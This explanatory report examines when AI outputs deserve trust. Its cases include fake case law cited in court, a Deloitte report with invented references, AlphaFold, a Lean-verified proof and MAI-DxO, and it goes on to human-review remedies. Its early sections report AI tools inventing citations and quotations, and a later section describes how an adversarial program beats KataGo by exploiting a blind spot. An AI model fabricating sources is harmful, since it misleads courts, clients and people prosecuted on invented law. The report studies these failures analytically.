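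In the best-known example, the New York judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it naive to have thought, as he did in 2023, that the publicity would teach other lawyers to be careful.

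Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the most widely used count of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. His database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fakes that no court discussed. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

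Most of these fakes did little harm because somebody noticed them, but some have reached official decisions. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because it relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the judge had signed it. American judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, which turns one party's argument into a court ruling.

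In England, a senior prosecutor relied on an invented case when she decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), she made the decision in April 2026, and her written record referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision called *R v J*. Her superior confirmed her decision six days later. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) disclosed the record in October, and the boy's lawyers then discovered that *R v J* did not exist. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

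The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error had not affected the outcome. Rose (2026) points out in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the CPS had made such a mistake before. According to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026), it had emerged in July that CPS lawyers had cited two fake cases in written submissions to the same court.

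### Why sanctions have not ended the practice

Judges have fined, suspended and publicly criticized lawyers for citing cases invented by AI, but some lawyers have done it again after a court caught them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent and promised not to do it again. A judge observed that he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

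Many of the people who file fakes aren't lawyers, so they can't be professionally disciplined. Of the American entries in Charlotin's database, 885 involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. They may never have heard of the New York case.

Lawyers account for 587 of the American entries, and their penalties are usually modest. Vaquill counts 116 entries with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment. The median payment is $3,000. If one unchecked brief in 50 led to a $3,000 penalty, the expected cost would be $60 a brief, which is less than many lawyers charge for half an hour.

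Low penalties can't be the whole explanation, because checking whether a case exists takes only a minute or two, and Free Law Project, the organisation behind Hicks's article, offers free tools for doing so. A lawyer who seriously expected to find a fake case would check, so many evidently don't expect to find one, even after years of publicity about fake citations.

One reason may be that people apply a warning too narrowly. Scientific American reports an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources wrongly and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about the summaries checked them more often, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students already trusted the chatbot's mathematics, and some said they were short of time. Similarly, a lawyer who knows that ChatGPT invents cases may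 still trust a product designed for law firms. In an April 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using such a product, Westlaw's CoCounsel, and a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

Sanctions may still have worked better than the totals suggest. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), but Charlotin told Scientific American in 2026 that new decisions had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. Meanwhile, more lawyers were using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings are increasing while decisions about fakes stay level, a smaller share of those filings may contain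 fakes. But judges may also have stopped writing about every fake they see, and nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Readers expect to test the claims in a court filing because it is one side's argument, but clients of a large consulting firm pay partly so that they don't have to test its advice. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which people on benefits can be penalised for not meeting their obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system behind the framework was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

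Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The following month, a journalist sent the department (DEWR) a list of errors that a welfare academic had found, according to correspondence the department released. On six pages, the report cited two nonexistent works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written a real book with a similar title. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that it also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

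The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to help analyse computer code. In September Deloitte told another department that it had also used AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, complained that Deloitte had never given her department that explanation. She demanded the return of the final instalment, and Deloitte repaid the A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's original value.

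Deloitte's chief executive apologised in a letter the next month, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Those processes were much of what the department had paid for. Clients could ask a chatbot for references themselves, but they hire a firm like Deloitte believing that its staff have read the sources it cites.

Deloitte corrected the references and maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood. That may well be true, because much of the review concerned computer code and business rules rather than legal scholarship. But if Deloitte could remove a source without changing the conclusion, the source had not been supporting it, and the original report had looked better researched than it was. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers made a similar change to a filing, deleting fake cases but keeping the statements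 of law that the cases supposedly supported. A federal court in Oregon held that this did not count as a correction.

Readers of the corrected report get little warning of what happened. The notice on DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" but not AI. Deloitte's own list of changes says it added a description of the AI use that the department had agreed to, but the list includes no similar disclosure about the citations.

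### Errors that were easy to check

Anyone with a phone could have looked up West Ham's fixtures, and a library catalogue would have shown that Crawford's supposed books did not exist. By contrast, sub-postmasters couldn't inspect Fujitsu's error logs, and Eric Loomis couldn't see how COMPAS weighed his record. Responsibility for chatbot errors is also often clear. In American courts, the lawyer who signs a filing answers for its contents, whatever tool produced them.

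These readers had no reason to check, because each could reasonably suppose that someone earlier had already done so. The silver commander had the word of an intelligence manager, the advisory group had the word of the police, and a chief prosecutor confirmed a decision that a senior colleague had already written up.

Adding readers can make it less likely that anyone checks a fact. Suppose five people handle a document and each has a 30% chance of checking a particular fact. The chance that nobody checks it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each person relaxes because four others will see the document, and their chance of checking falls to 5%, the fact goes unchecked 77% of the time. A single reader who knew nobody else would look, and who checked 80% of the time, would leave it unchecked only 20% of the time.

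Outsiders who had no reason to assume the work was correct found the errors in the prosecution and the Deloitte review. The boy's lawyers were trying to stop the case against him, and the academic knew the field well enough to doubt the references.

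## Systems that do outperform people, and how they earned trust

An academic who had no reason to trust Deloitte found the invented references in the firm's review. Some AI systems have faced much harder tests, set by opponents trying to beat them or by scientists who already had the right answers, and have outperformed the people who were previously the best at the task. The oldest of these systems play board games.

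### Games against champions

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov was trying hard to win, and anyone could replay the moves. But six games are weak evidence, because a player only as strong as the opponent will win a six-game match about a third of the time. Later matches left less doubt. In 2006 a commercial program, Deep Fritz, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, and champions have since had little reason to play computers on equal terms.

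Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn past results into predictions. If two players have ratings *a* and *b*, the formula predicts that the first will score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

points a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A 400-point advantage gives about 0.91. A player whose rating is too high will score less than the formula predicts and lose rating points, so games soon correct an inflated opinion of a program.

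Go took longer. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, searched through possible moves using two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate the chance of winning from a position. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. The following winter a newer version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, a streak an equally matched player would have less than a one in a quintillion chance of achieving.

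Professionals then began to study with Go programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves and found that their quality rose after AlphaGo appeared. It used a Go program to judge the moves, which would be circular if the programs hadn't already shown their strength by winning.

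### Blind tests against laboratory structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence.

Since 1994, researchers have tested methods of predicting protein structure every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers give competing teams only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out, or are about to, but have not published. Assessors then compare each prediction with the laboratory's structure without knowing which team sent it. Nobody can look up the answers or train a program on them, and the developers don't choose the test cases.

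The main score measures how closely the predicted structure matches the real one when the two are overlaid. It averages the percentages of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82.

In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 in a contest to predict protein structures. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory methods. Competing teams could use their own expertise as well as their software, so AlphaFold outperformed specialists with good tools.

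AlphaFold also gives every amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its developers advise users to treat regions scoring above 90 as highly accurate and not to interpret the shape of regions below 50. A biologist can therefore rely on one part of a prediction and disregard another. Similar scores could have helped the advisory group in Birmingham when it received a police report that mixed researched statements with something a chatbot had made up.

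Outsiders can test the confidence scores too. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with laboratory data and found substantial errors in about a tenth of the highest-confidence parts. A drug designer who needs the exact position of a few atoms should still get a laboratory structure. AlphaFold's developers have also said they have not validated it for predicting the effects of mutations, which matters to a doctor who might use it to judge whether a patient's mutation is harmful.

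### A proof that a computer can check

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works on large matrices, by treating the quarters of each matrix as its entries. Doubling *n* then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as *n* to the power log₂7, or about *n*^2.81.

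Mathematicians wanted to know how low this exponent can go. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries, and many expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 they had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated proofs showing that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. One, from 2 October, gave a method that achieves it, and another, from 24 November, showed that no method can do better.

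Mathematicians soon confirmed the first result in the traditional way. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an independent proof by Rafael Pass and extensions by two other groups. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out the method for other specialists.

The November paper is 111 pages long and draws on other new papers, so few people could check it quickly by reading. But OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. A reader then has to trust the checking program rather than the AI that found the proof, and be sure that the statement it checked means what they think it means. Maier calls the file containing the statement short and readable.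 It lists the permitted operations, counts each as one step, requires the output to equal the product exactly and defines the exponent.

Other people can run the check themselves. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the proof's 257,771 lines of code. The proof passed two separate checking programs, used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no placeholders for missing steps.

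With a checker like this, people can get reliable results from an unreliable system. If an AI system writes 1,000 proofs, only ten of them correct, and Lean accepts exactly those ten, a mathematician can build on them. An insurer's prediction of when a patient will be well enough to leave a nursing home has no such checker.

The Lean version covers slightly less than the paper. It doesn't allow division, though Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving division out does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. It also omits the paper's more precise bound for each matrix size. OpenAI has warned that results it has not put into Lean may contain errors, and in October it withdrew three such manuscripts in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found. Readers can therefore tell which results have a machine-checked proof and which still need careful reading.

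### Diagnosis in a simulated clinic

The diagnostic system MAI-DxO has less evidence supporting it than the other three, although its lead over people is striking. Microsoft published its study of MAI-DxO in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system uses a single language model to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one reviews the work, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

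In the test that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system received a short summary of a real case that didn't reveal the diagnosis. It could then ask questions and order tests, one turn at a time. A program called the gatekeeper answered from the full case report, and invented a realistic result if the report had none. When the system settled on a diagnosis, another program compared it with the true one and rated it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

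MAI-DxO, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, was right on 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money was right on 81% of the difficult cases.

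This is good evidence that MAI-DxO does better than a general physician working alone on written cases. But a hospital patient with a baffling illness usually sees several specialists, and Microsoft did not test such teams. The system used a panel of five simulated doctors, while each physician had no colleagues to consult. The 14-point difference between physicians with and without references suggests how much the conditions can matter. The study didn't compare MAI-DxO with the best diagnosticians, so it can't show that the system is superhuman.

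### What earned these systems their authority

| | Compared with | How others can check an output | Signal of uncertainty | Stated or known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess and Go engines** | World champions, in full games | Play the move and see who wins | Estimated chance of winning | Positions that normal play rarely produces |
| **AlphaFold 2** | Leading research teams, on unpublished structures | Compare it with a laboratory structure | Confidence score for each part | Effects of mutations |
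| **OpenAI's matrix proof** | Five decades of work by mathematicians | Run the proof through Lean | Separate labels for results in Lean and results not in Lean | Division, and exact bounds for particular sizes |
| **MAI-DxO** | General physicians working alone | Order a test that would confirm the diagnosis | Ranked list of likely diseases | Specialist teams and patients' health not studied |

A fair comparison with strong people matters most when nobody can check an individual output at the time. A Go player can't verify a program's strange move by thinking harder, but can reasonably follow it if the program has beaten every champion. The comparison also has to test the work people will use the system for. A Go engine meets this condition because the champions it beat were playing the same game that its users play. Dressel and Farid made such a comparison for COMPAS twenty years after the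 software appeared, and found that it did no better than groups of untrained volunteers.

When an output is easy to check, the system's past record matters much less. Mathematicians don't need to know how many of OpenAI's other proofs failed before they use one that the proof checker Lean has accepted. If a program suggests that a patient has scurvy, a doctor can order a blood test for vitamin C.

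Errors also have to come to light. A Go program that misjudges a position loses the game, and a bad prediction in CASP gets a low score even if its makers were sure of it. By contrast, the Post Office could use Horizon for years without its own records showing anything wrong, and an insurer could wrongly deny claims for years without its records showing the mistakes.

Signals of uncertainty and stated limits help people decide when to stop following a system, but only if they are informative. A confidence score that is high on every answer, right or wrong, doesn't help people judge which answers to trust.

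### Opaque systems with good records

Go engines are opaque, which many people consider the problem with systems like COMPAS. In its second game against Lee, which it won, AlphaGo placed its 37th move where professionals hardly ever play, and some expert commentators at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind's engineers could see that the program had put the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000, but they couldn't find a reason for the move in the millions of numbers in its networks.

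Transparency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A defendant could work through Dressel and Farid's two-factor model by hand, but it was no more accurate than COMPAS.

People can document a system's performance thoroughly without understanding how it works. Anyone can download KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, play thousands of games against it and publish the results, even though nobody fully understands how its network chooses moves. Similarly, Eric Loomis's judge could have known COMPAS's error rate without knowing how the tool worked.

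Opacity is still a problem, because people who can't tell why a system succeeds have trouble predicting where it will fail. They may learn this only when somebody finds a failure, either by accident or by looking for one.

### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to beat any human professional.

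The attacking program is bad at Go, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by drawing KataGo into a particular kind of position. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time and loses dozens of stones at once. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays high until rescue is impossible, so a user watching that number would usually get no warning.

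Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without computer help during play. Even a fairly weak player can see that the ring is in danger.

These results also violate the Elo formula's assumption that a single number can describe each player's strength. KataGo beats the professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. Under the formula, a program that scores 97% against KataGo should be rated about 600 points higher and should therefore easily beat every human.

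Repairs have only partly worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three kinds:

- KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training;
- the researchers put it through repeated rounds in which they trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it;
- they built a new program around a different type of neural network.

Some of these defences stopped the original attack. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defence, and these attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively, mostly with variations on the original attack.

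KataGo's blind spot hardly matters to someone who uses it to review their own games, because ordinary opponents almost never create the positions that expose it. People came to treat KataGo as an authority because of its record against players who were trying to play good Go. A record like that is much less reassuring when someone can profit from finding a system's blind spot, as a fraudster could with software that approves payments.

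### From the simulated clinic to a real one

A system can also lose its advantage without an opponent if real cases differ from test cases. Face recognition software makes very few mistakes on good portraits but does worse on poor camera images.

MAI-DxO's test cases came from case reports and hospital records, so a doctor had already examined each patient, chosen which details to record and made a diagnosis. A patient in a clinic may forget to mention an old operation, describe a pain misleadingly or turn out to have nothing wrong. The gatekeeper also didn't simulate problems such as annoyance at a question or a blood sample sent to the wrong laboratory. The emergency cases were simulations too, although they make the results more relevant to ordinary medicine.

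A correct diagnosis is also only part of what patients need. The study did not measure whether they would have received better treatment or lived longer. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians reach independently. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has not given a start date. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with the system being more than twice as accurate as general physicians. A hospital manager who reads only that might buy the system for work nobody has tested it on.

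### Knowing a great deal and guessing anyway

Strength in one area can also hide a weakness in another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first in a test of scientific research tasks and second in one of physics reasoning, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was also second in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the testing firm's set of factual questions on many subjects. But at its maximum effort setting, it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%.

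The 59% is easy to misread as the share of Astra's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis calls it a hallucination rate, and it leaves out all the questions the model got right. If a model answers a share *a* of all questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest, then the share of its answers that are wrong is

*g* × (1 − *a*) / (*a* + *g* × (1 − *a*)).

Here are two imaginary models, the more knowledgeable of which guesses as often as Astra.

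| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knows more, guesses 59% of the time** | 60 | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| **Knows less, guesses 10% of the time** | 50 | 5 | 45 | 9% |

The first model is better for a quiz team, but the second is much better for someone who will copy answers into a police report without checking them, because its answers are wrong less often and it admits when it doesn't know. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would place the first higher for both purposes.

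A test can also be designed to discourage guessing. The firm's overall index gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and not guessing a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If each score counts in proportion to its weight, a model that knows 60 of 100 answers and declines the other 40 would earn 6 points for accuracy and 5 for not guessing, a total of 11. If it guessed on those 40 and got ten right, it would earn 7 points for accuracy and none for not guessing, a total of 7.

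A scientist who has watched Astra solve hard physics problems has good reason to rely on it for more of them, especially where they can check its work. But they have learned very little about whether to believe its answer when they ask who wrote an obscure book.

### Should a better source replace your own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what you should do with your own reasons even when a source has earned its authority on the exact question you are asking. Linda Zagzebski, building on work by Joseph Raz, argues that the authority's verdict should replace them. Lange calls the version of this view for machines AI preemptionism and rejects it in favor of the total-evidence view, on which you should weigh the output together with all your other evidence.

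The case for replacing your own judgment with a better source's starts from the track-record argument, which holds that mixing the two will on average make you less accurate. The way people weigh evidence strengthens this case. A good system has usually taken account of the facts that led you to your opinion, so if you add them back in, you count them twice. People also tend to give their own impressions too much weight. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 working alone. Simply following the better source doesn't require the skill at weighing evidence that people seem to lack.

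Lange has three main objections to replacing your own reasons with an authority's. The authority can miss something that you know, and a system's impressive record makes people assume that it has already taken everything into account. People who have put their own reasons aside also can't notice when the sources around them have become corrupt. And a machine may give only a verdict, so a doctor who replaces their reasons with it ends up believing something without knowing why.

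He sees practical advantages in weighing the evidence. Doctors who keep looking for exceptions keep the skills they will need when the system fails. A person may also notice errors the system can't, which is a reason for keeping people in control that doesn't depend on any moral view about who ought to decide.

字母榜 describes a case from Microsoft's study in which a patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. An ordinary GPT-5 model focused on possible nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, which were both in the record. It suggested scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C, and a blood test confirmed it.

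A physician might read the same record before the blood test and think nerve damage is more likely. If the system's 83% accuracy applies to this case, then on the replacement view the physician should accept that the patient probably has scurvy. The weak legs that suggested nerve damage were in the record, so the system's diagnosis already takes them into account.

On the total-evidence view, the physician's hunch can count as evidence, but it may not count for much. Suppose physicians have such a hunch in 60% of cases when the system is right and 70% when it is wrong. Before the hunch, the odds that the system was right were 83 to 17, or about 4.9. Multiplying them by 60/70 gives 4.2, or a probability of 81%, so scurvy is still by far the best diagnosis. A physician who weighs the hunch correctly will do as well as one who ignores it, and a physician who gives it too much weight will do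 worse than both.

Now suppose the physician knows that the patient has taken vitamin C tablets every day since the operation, which isn't in the record. Suppose also that this would be true of 5% of similar patients with scurvy and 50% of those without it. The odds of scurvy fall to a tenth of what they were, about 0.49, and the probability drops from 83% to 33%. If the physician replaced this evidence with the system's verdict, they would be ignoring the most important fact in the case.

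Defenders of replacement have a good answer to this. They can say that the system is an authority only on questions where it has the relevant facts, so a missing fact is a reason to doubt that it is better placed than the physician in this case. Lange notes that two of them, Constantin and Grundmann, allow for doubts about a source's credibility. The physician could then tell the system about the tablets and ask again, as Lange also recommends.

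With that answer, the two views give the same practical advice about both versions of the case. Under his rule, too, a person defers by default and reconsiders only for particular reasons, such as new evidence. The views still differ on whether your own reading of facts the system has already considered should count at all. In principle it should, since even a weak hunch carries some information. But for people who can't tell how unreliable their hunches are, replacement may be the better habit, as long as they watch for facts the system doesn't have.

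This all assumes that the 83% applies to the patient. One reason Lange gives for not deferring to a system is that the question falls outside the area in which it was validated, and MAI-DxO has not yet been validated in real clinics. He thinks few current systems meet his conditions, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close after rigorous clinical trials. The physician in the example can act without resolving the philosophical disagreement, because a vitamin C test is simple and both views support ordering one.

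### An objection to the word "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI systems superhuman at all. She argues that the word means "human, but more so", like Superman, who is stronger than people but also loves and grieves as they do. We don't call cheetahs superhuman for outrunning us. In her view, AI systems have no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence, so calling them superhuman implies that these aren't an important part of being human, and encourages people to think of themselves as slow machines for completing tasks.

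At a conference in 2023, she raised this with Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who warns about losing control of superhuman AI. By her account, he asked why a silicon machine could not perform any computation that a brain does. This may be a good argument about what machines could one day do, but it doesn't address her complaint about what the word suggests.

A better reply is to use the word "superhuman" only for a named task. The claim that KataGo is superhuman at Go, against opponents who play normally, implies nothing about love or moral intelligence, and anyone can test it by playing. Vallor allows this use, since she distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman. She objects to the broader claim that a system is superhuman because it beats people at "a vast array of tasks", which is how Bengio's website defined superhuman AI.

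Her objection to that broader use is persuasive even to readers who don't share her views about consciousness. Someone who hears that a program has human abilities and more will expect it to notice whatever an ordinary person would, including that a large ring of stones is about to be captured.

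## Whether human review, explanations and appeals correct the problem

A Go program that overlooks a threatened ring of stones loses the game, and its developers can see what went wrong. But when an institution acts on a wrong output, the person harmed is often outside the institution, and it can be hard to say who inside it is responsible. The usual remedies are to have someone review the output, to give the reviewer an explanation of it, or to let the people affected appeal. All three remedies depend on somebody having both the power and a reason to correct the error.

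### Who answers for an error

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. Such an operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them,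 but American news reports focused on the pilots. The pilots did make a serious mistake, but the certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under those rules only the pilots had failed.

The sub-postmasters also fit this description, since the Post Office protected Horizon's reputation by treating the shortfalls it showed as their losses. But their case conflicts with Elish's expectation that moral crumple zones form soon after a highly publicised accident. Elish's contrasting case is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine whose software delivered massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer, perhaps because the technicians couldn't have known, and because inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault when the story came out. Horizon's faults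 also came to light slowly, and its users couldn't see them either, but the courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters. One difference is that the Post Office, which depended on Horizon, also ran most of the investigations.

The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sinks" for structures that DeLong (2024) summarises as places where things clearly go wrong but there is no one to blame. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve a balance sheet. A guest later arrives to find that the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to reach the executive. In Davies's account, a sink stops affected people's complaints from changing how the system operates. Horizon's helpline had this effect when it told callers that nobody else was having trouble.

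Davies also proposes that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. If NaviHealth's case managers really had to keep stays within 1% of the projected length, they could fairly be held accountable for very little of what happened to their patients.

In agency laundering, there is a responsible person, who hides behind a process. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, imagine a department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself but would face angry colleagues, so she appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it, and then says that the committee decided. Software can play the same part as the committee. Under their definition, a person launders their agency when they:

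- are morally responsible for some area;
- bring in a process, person or machine that helps to cause what happens there;
- present it as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
- thereby obscure how far they caused the outcome themselves;
- and so fail to account for it properly.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A chair who appoints the same committee because she believes in departmental democracy only has to explain why she appointed it.

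The arrest of Angela Lipps nearly fits this definition, because the charging documents reportedly credited face recognition software with a comparison that a detective had made by eye. UnitedHealth, by contrast, says in its defence that people, not software, made every denial. If the plaintiffs are right, the doctors' role obscured the software's, which also fits the definition because a person can serve as the cover.

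These accounts conflict over whether there is a culprit to find. Rubel and colleagues look for a decision-maker who owes an explanation. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that managers create some sinks to protect themselves, but that others arise because ordinary ideas of accountability are hard to apply when an organisation makes decisions on an industrial scale. His example is the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which one can blame on engineers who ignored warnings about rubber seals in cold weather, poor communication with NASA, a change in NASA's launch policy or NASA's competition for funds. All of these explanations can be true at once.

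The conflict affects the choice of remedy. Where an accountability sink leaves no one to blame for an error, making a reviewer personally liable provides someone. But if the reviewer can't stop the error, liability only creates a moral crumple zone, where the reviewer takes the blame for something they couldn't control. Liability is not always enough even when the reviewer can catch the error. Lawyers answer for their court filings and can easily check them, yet some still cite cases that don't exist.

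### Whether people can do the review

Governments have relied heavily on human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State lets its agencies use face recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

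Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what human-review rules require. He also thinks the rules do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed tool by pointing to the person who will check it. When the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that person, so on this view a legal requirement for human review can create a moral crumple zone.

Lipps's case supports Green, because a detective and then prosecutors reviewed the evidence and she still went to jail. But review has also worked. Safety staff cancelled the gun alert at Kenwood High School within two minutes, and West Fargo's detectives, who had the same match as Fargo's, charged nobody. It is therefore useful to ask what the successful reviewers had that the others lacked.

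In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that a reviewer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to prevent harm. In their view, a reviewer has no such power if the stop button is broken or if the organisation ignores objections by default. Someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose control of their attention because nothing happens for hours.

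If a person has the power, knowledge and self-control, we can also fairly hold them responsible. We can use these conditions to tell a negligent reviewer from a moral crumple zone. The principal at Kenwood had the power to stop the alert but missed the cancellation. A case manager under a 1% target might know that a patient needed more time but lack the power to act on it.

Reviewers also need enough time to use what they know. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli military system that produced lists of potential targets in the Gaza war. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

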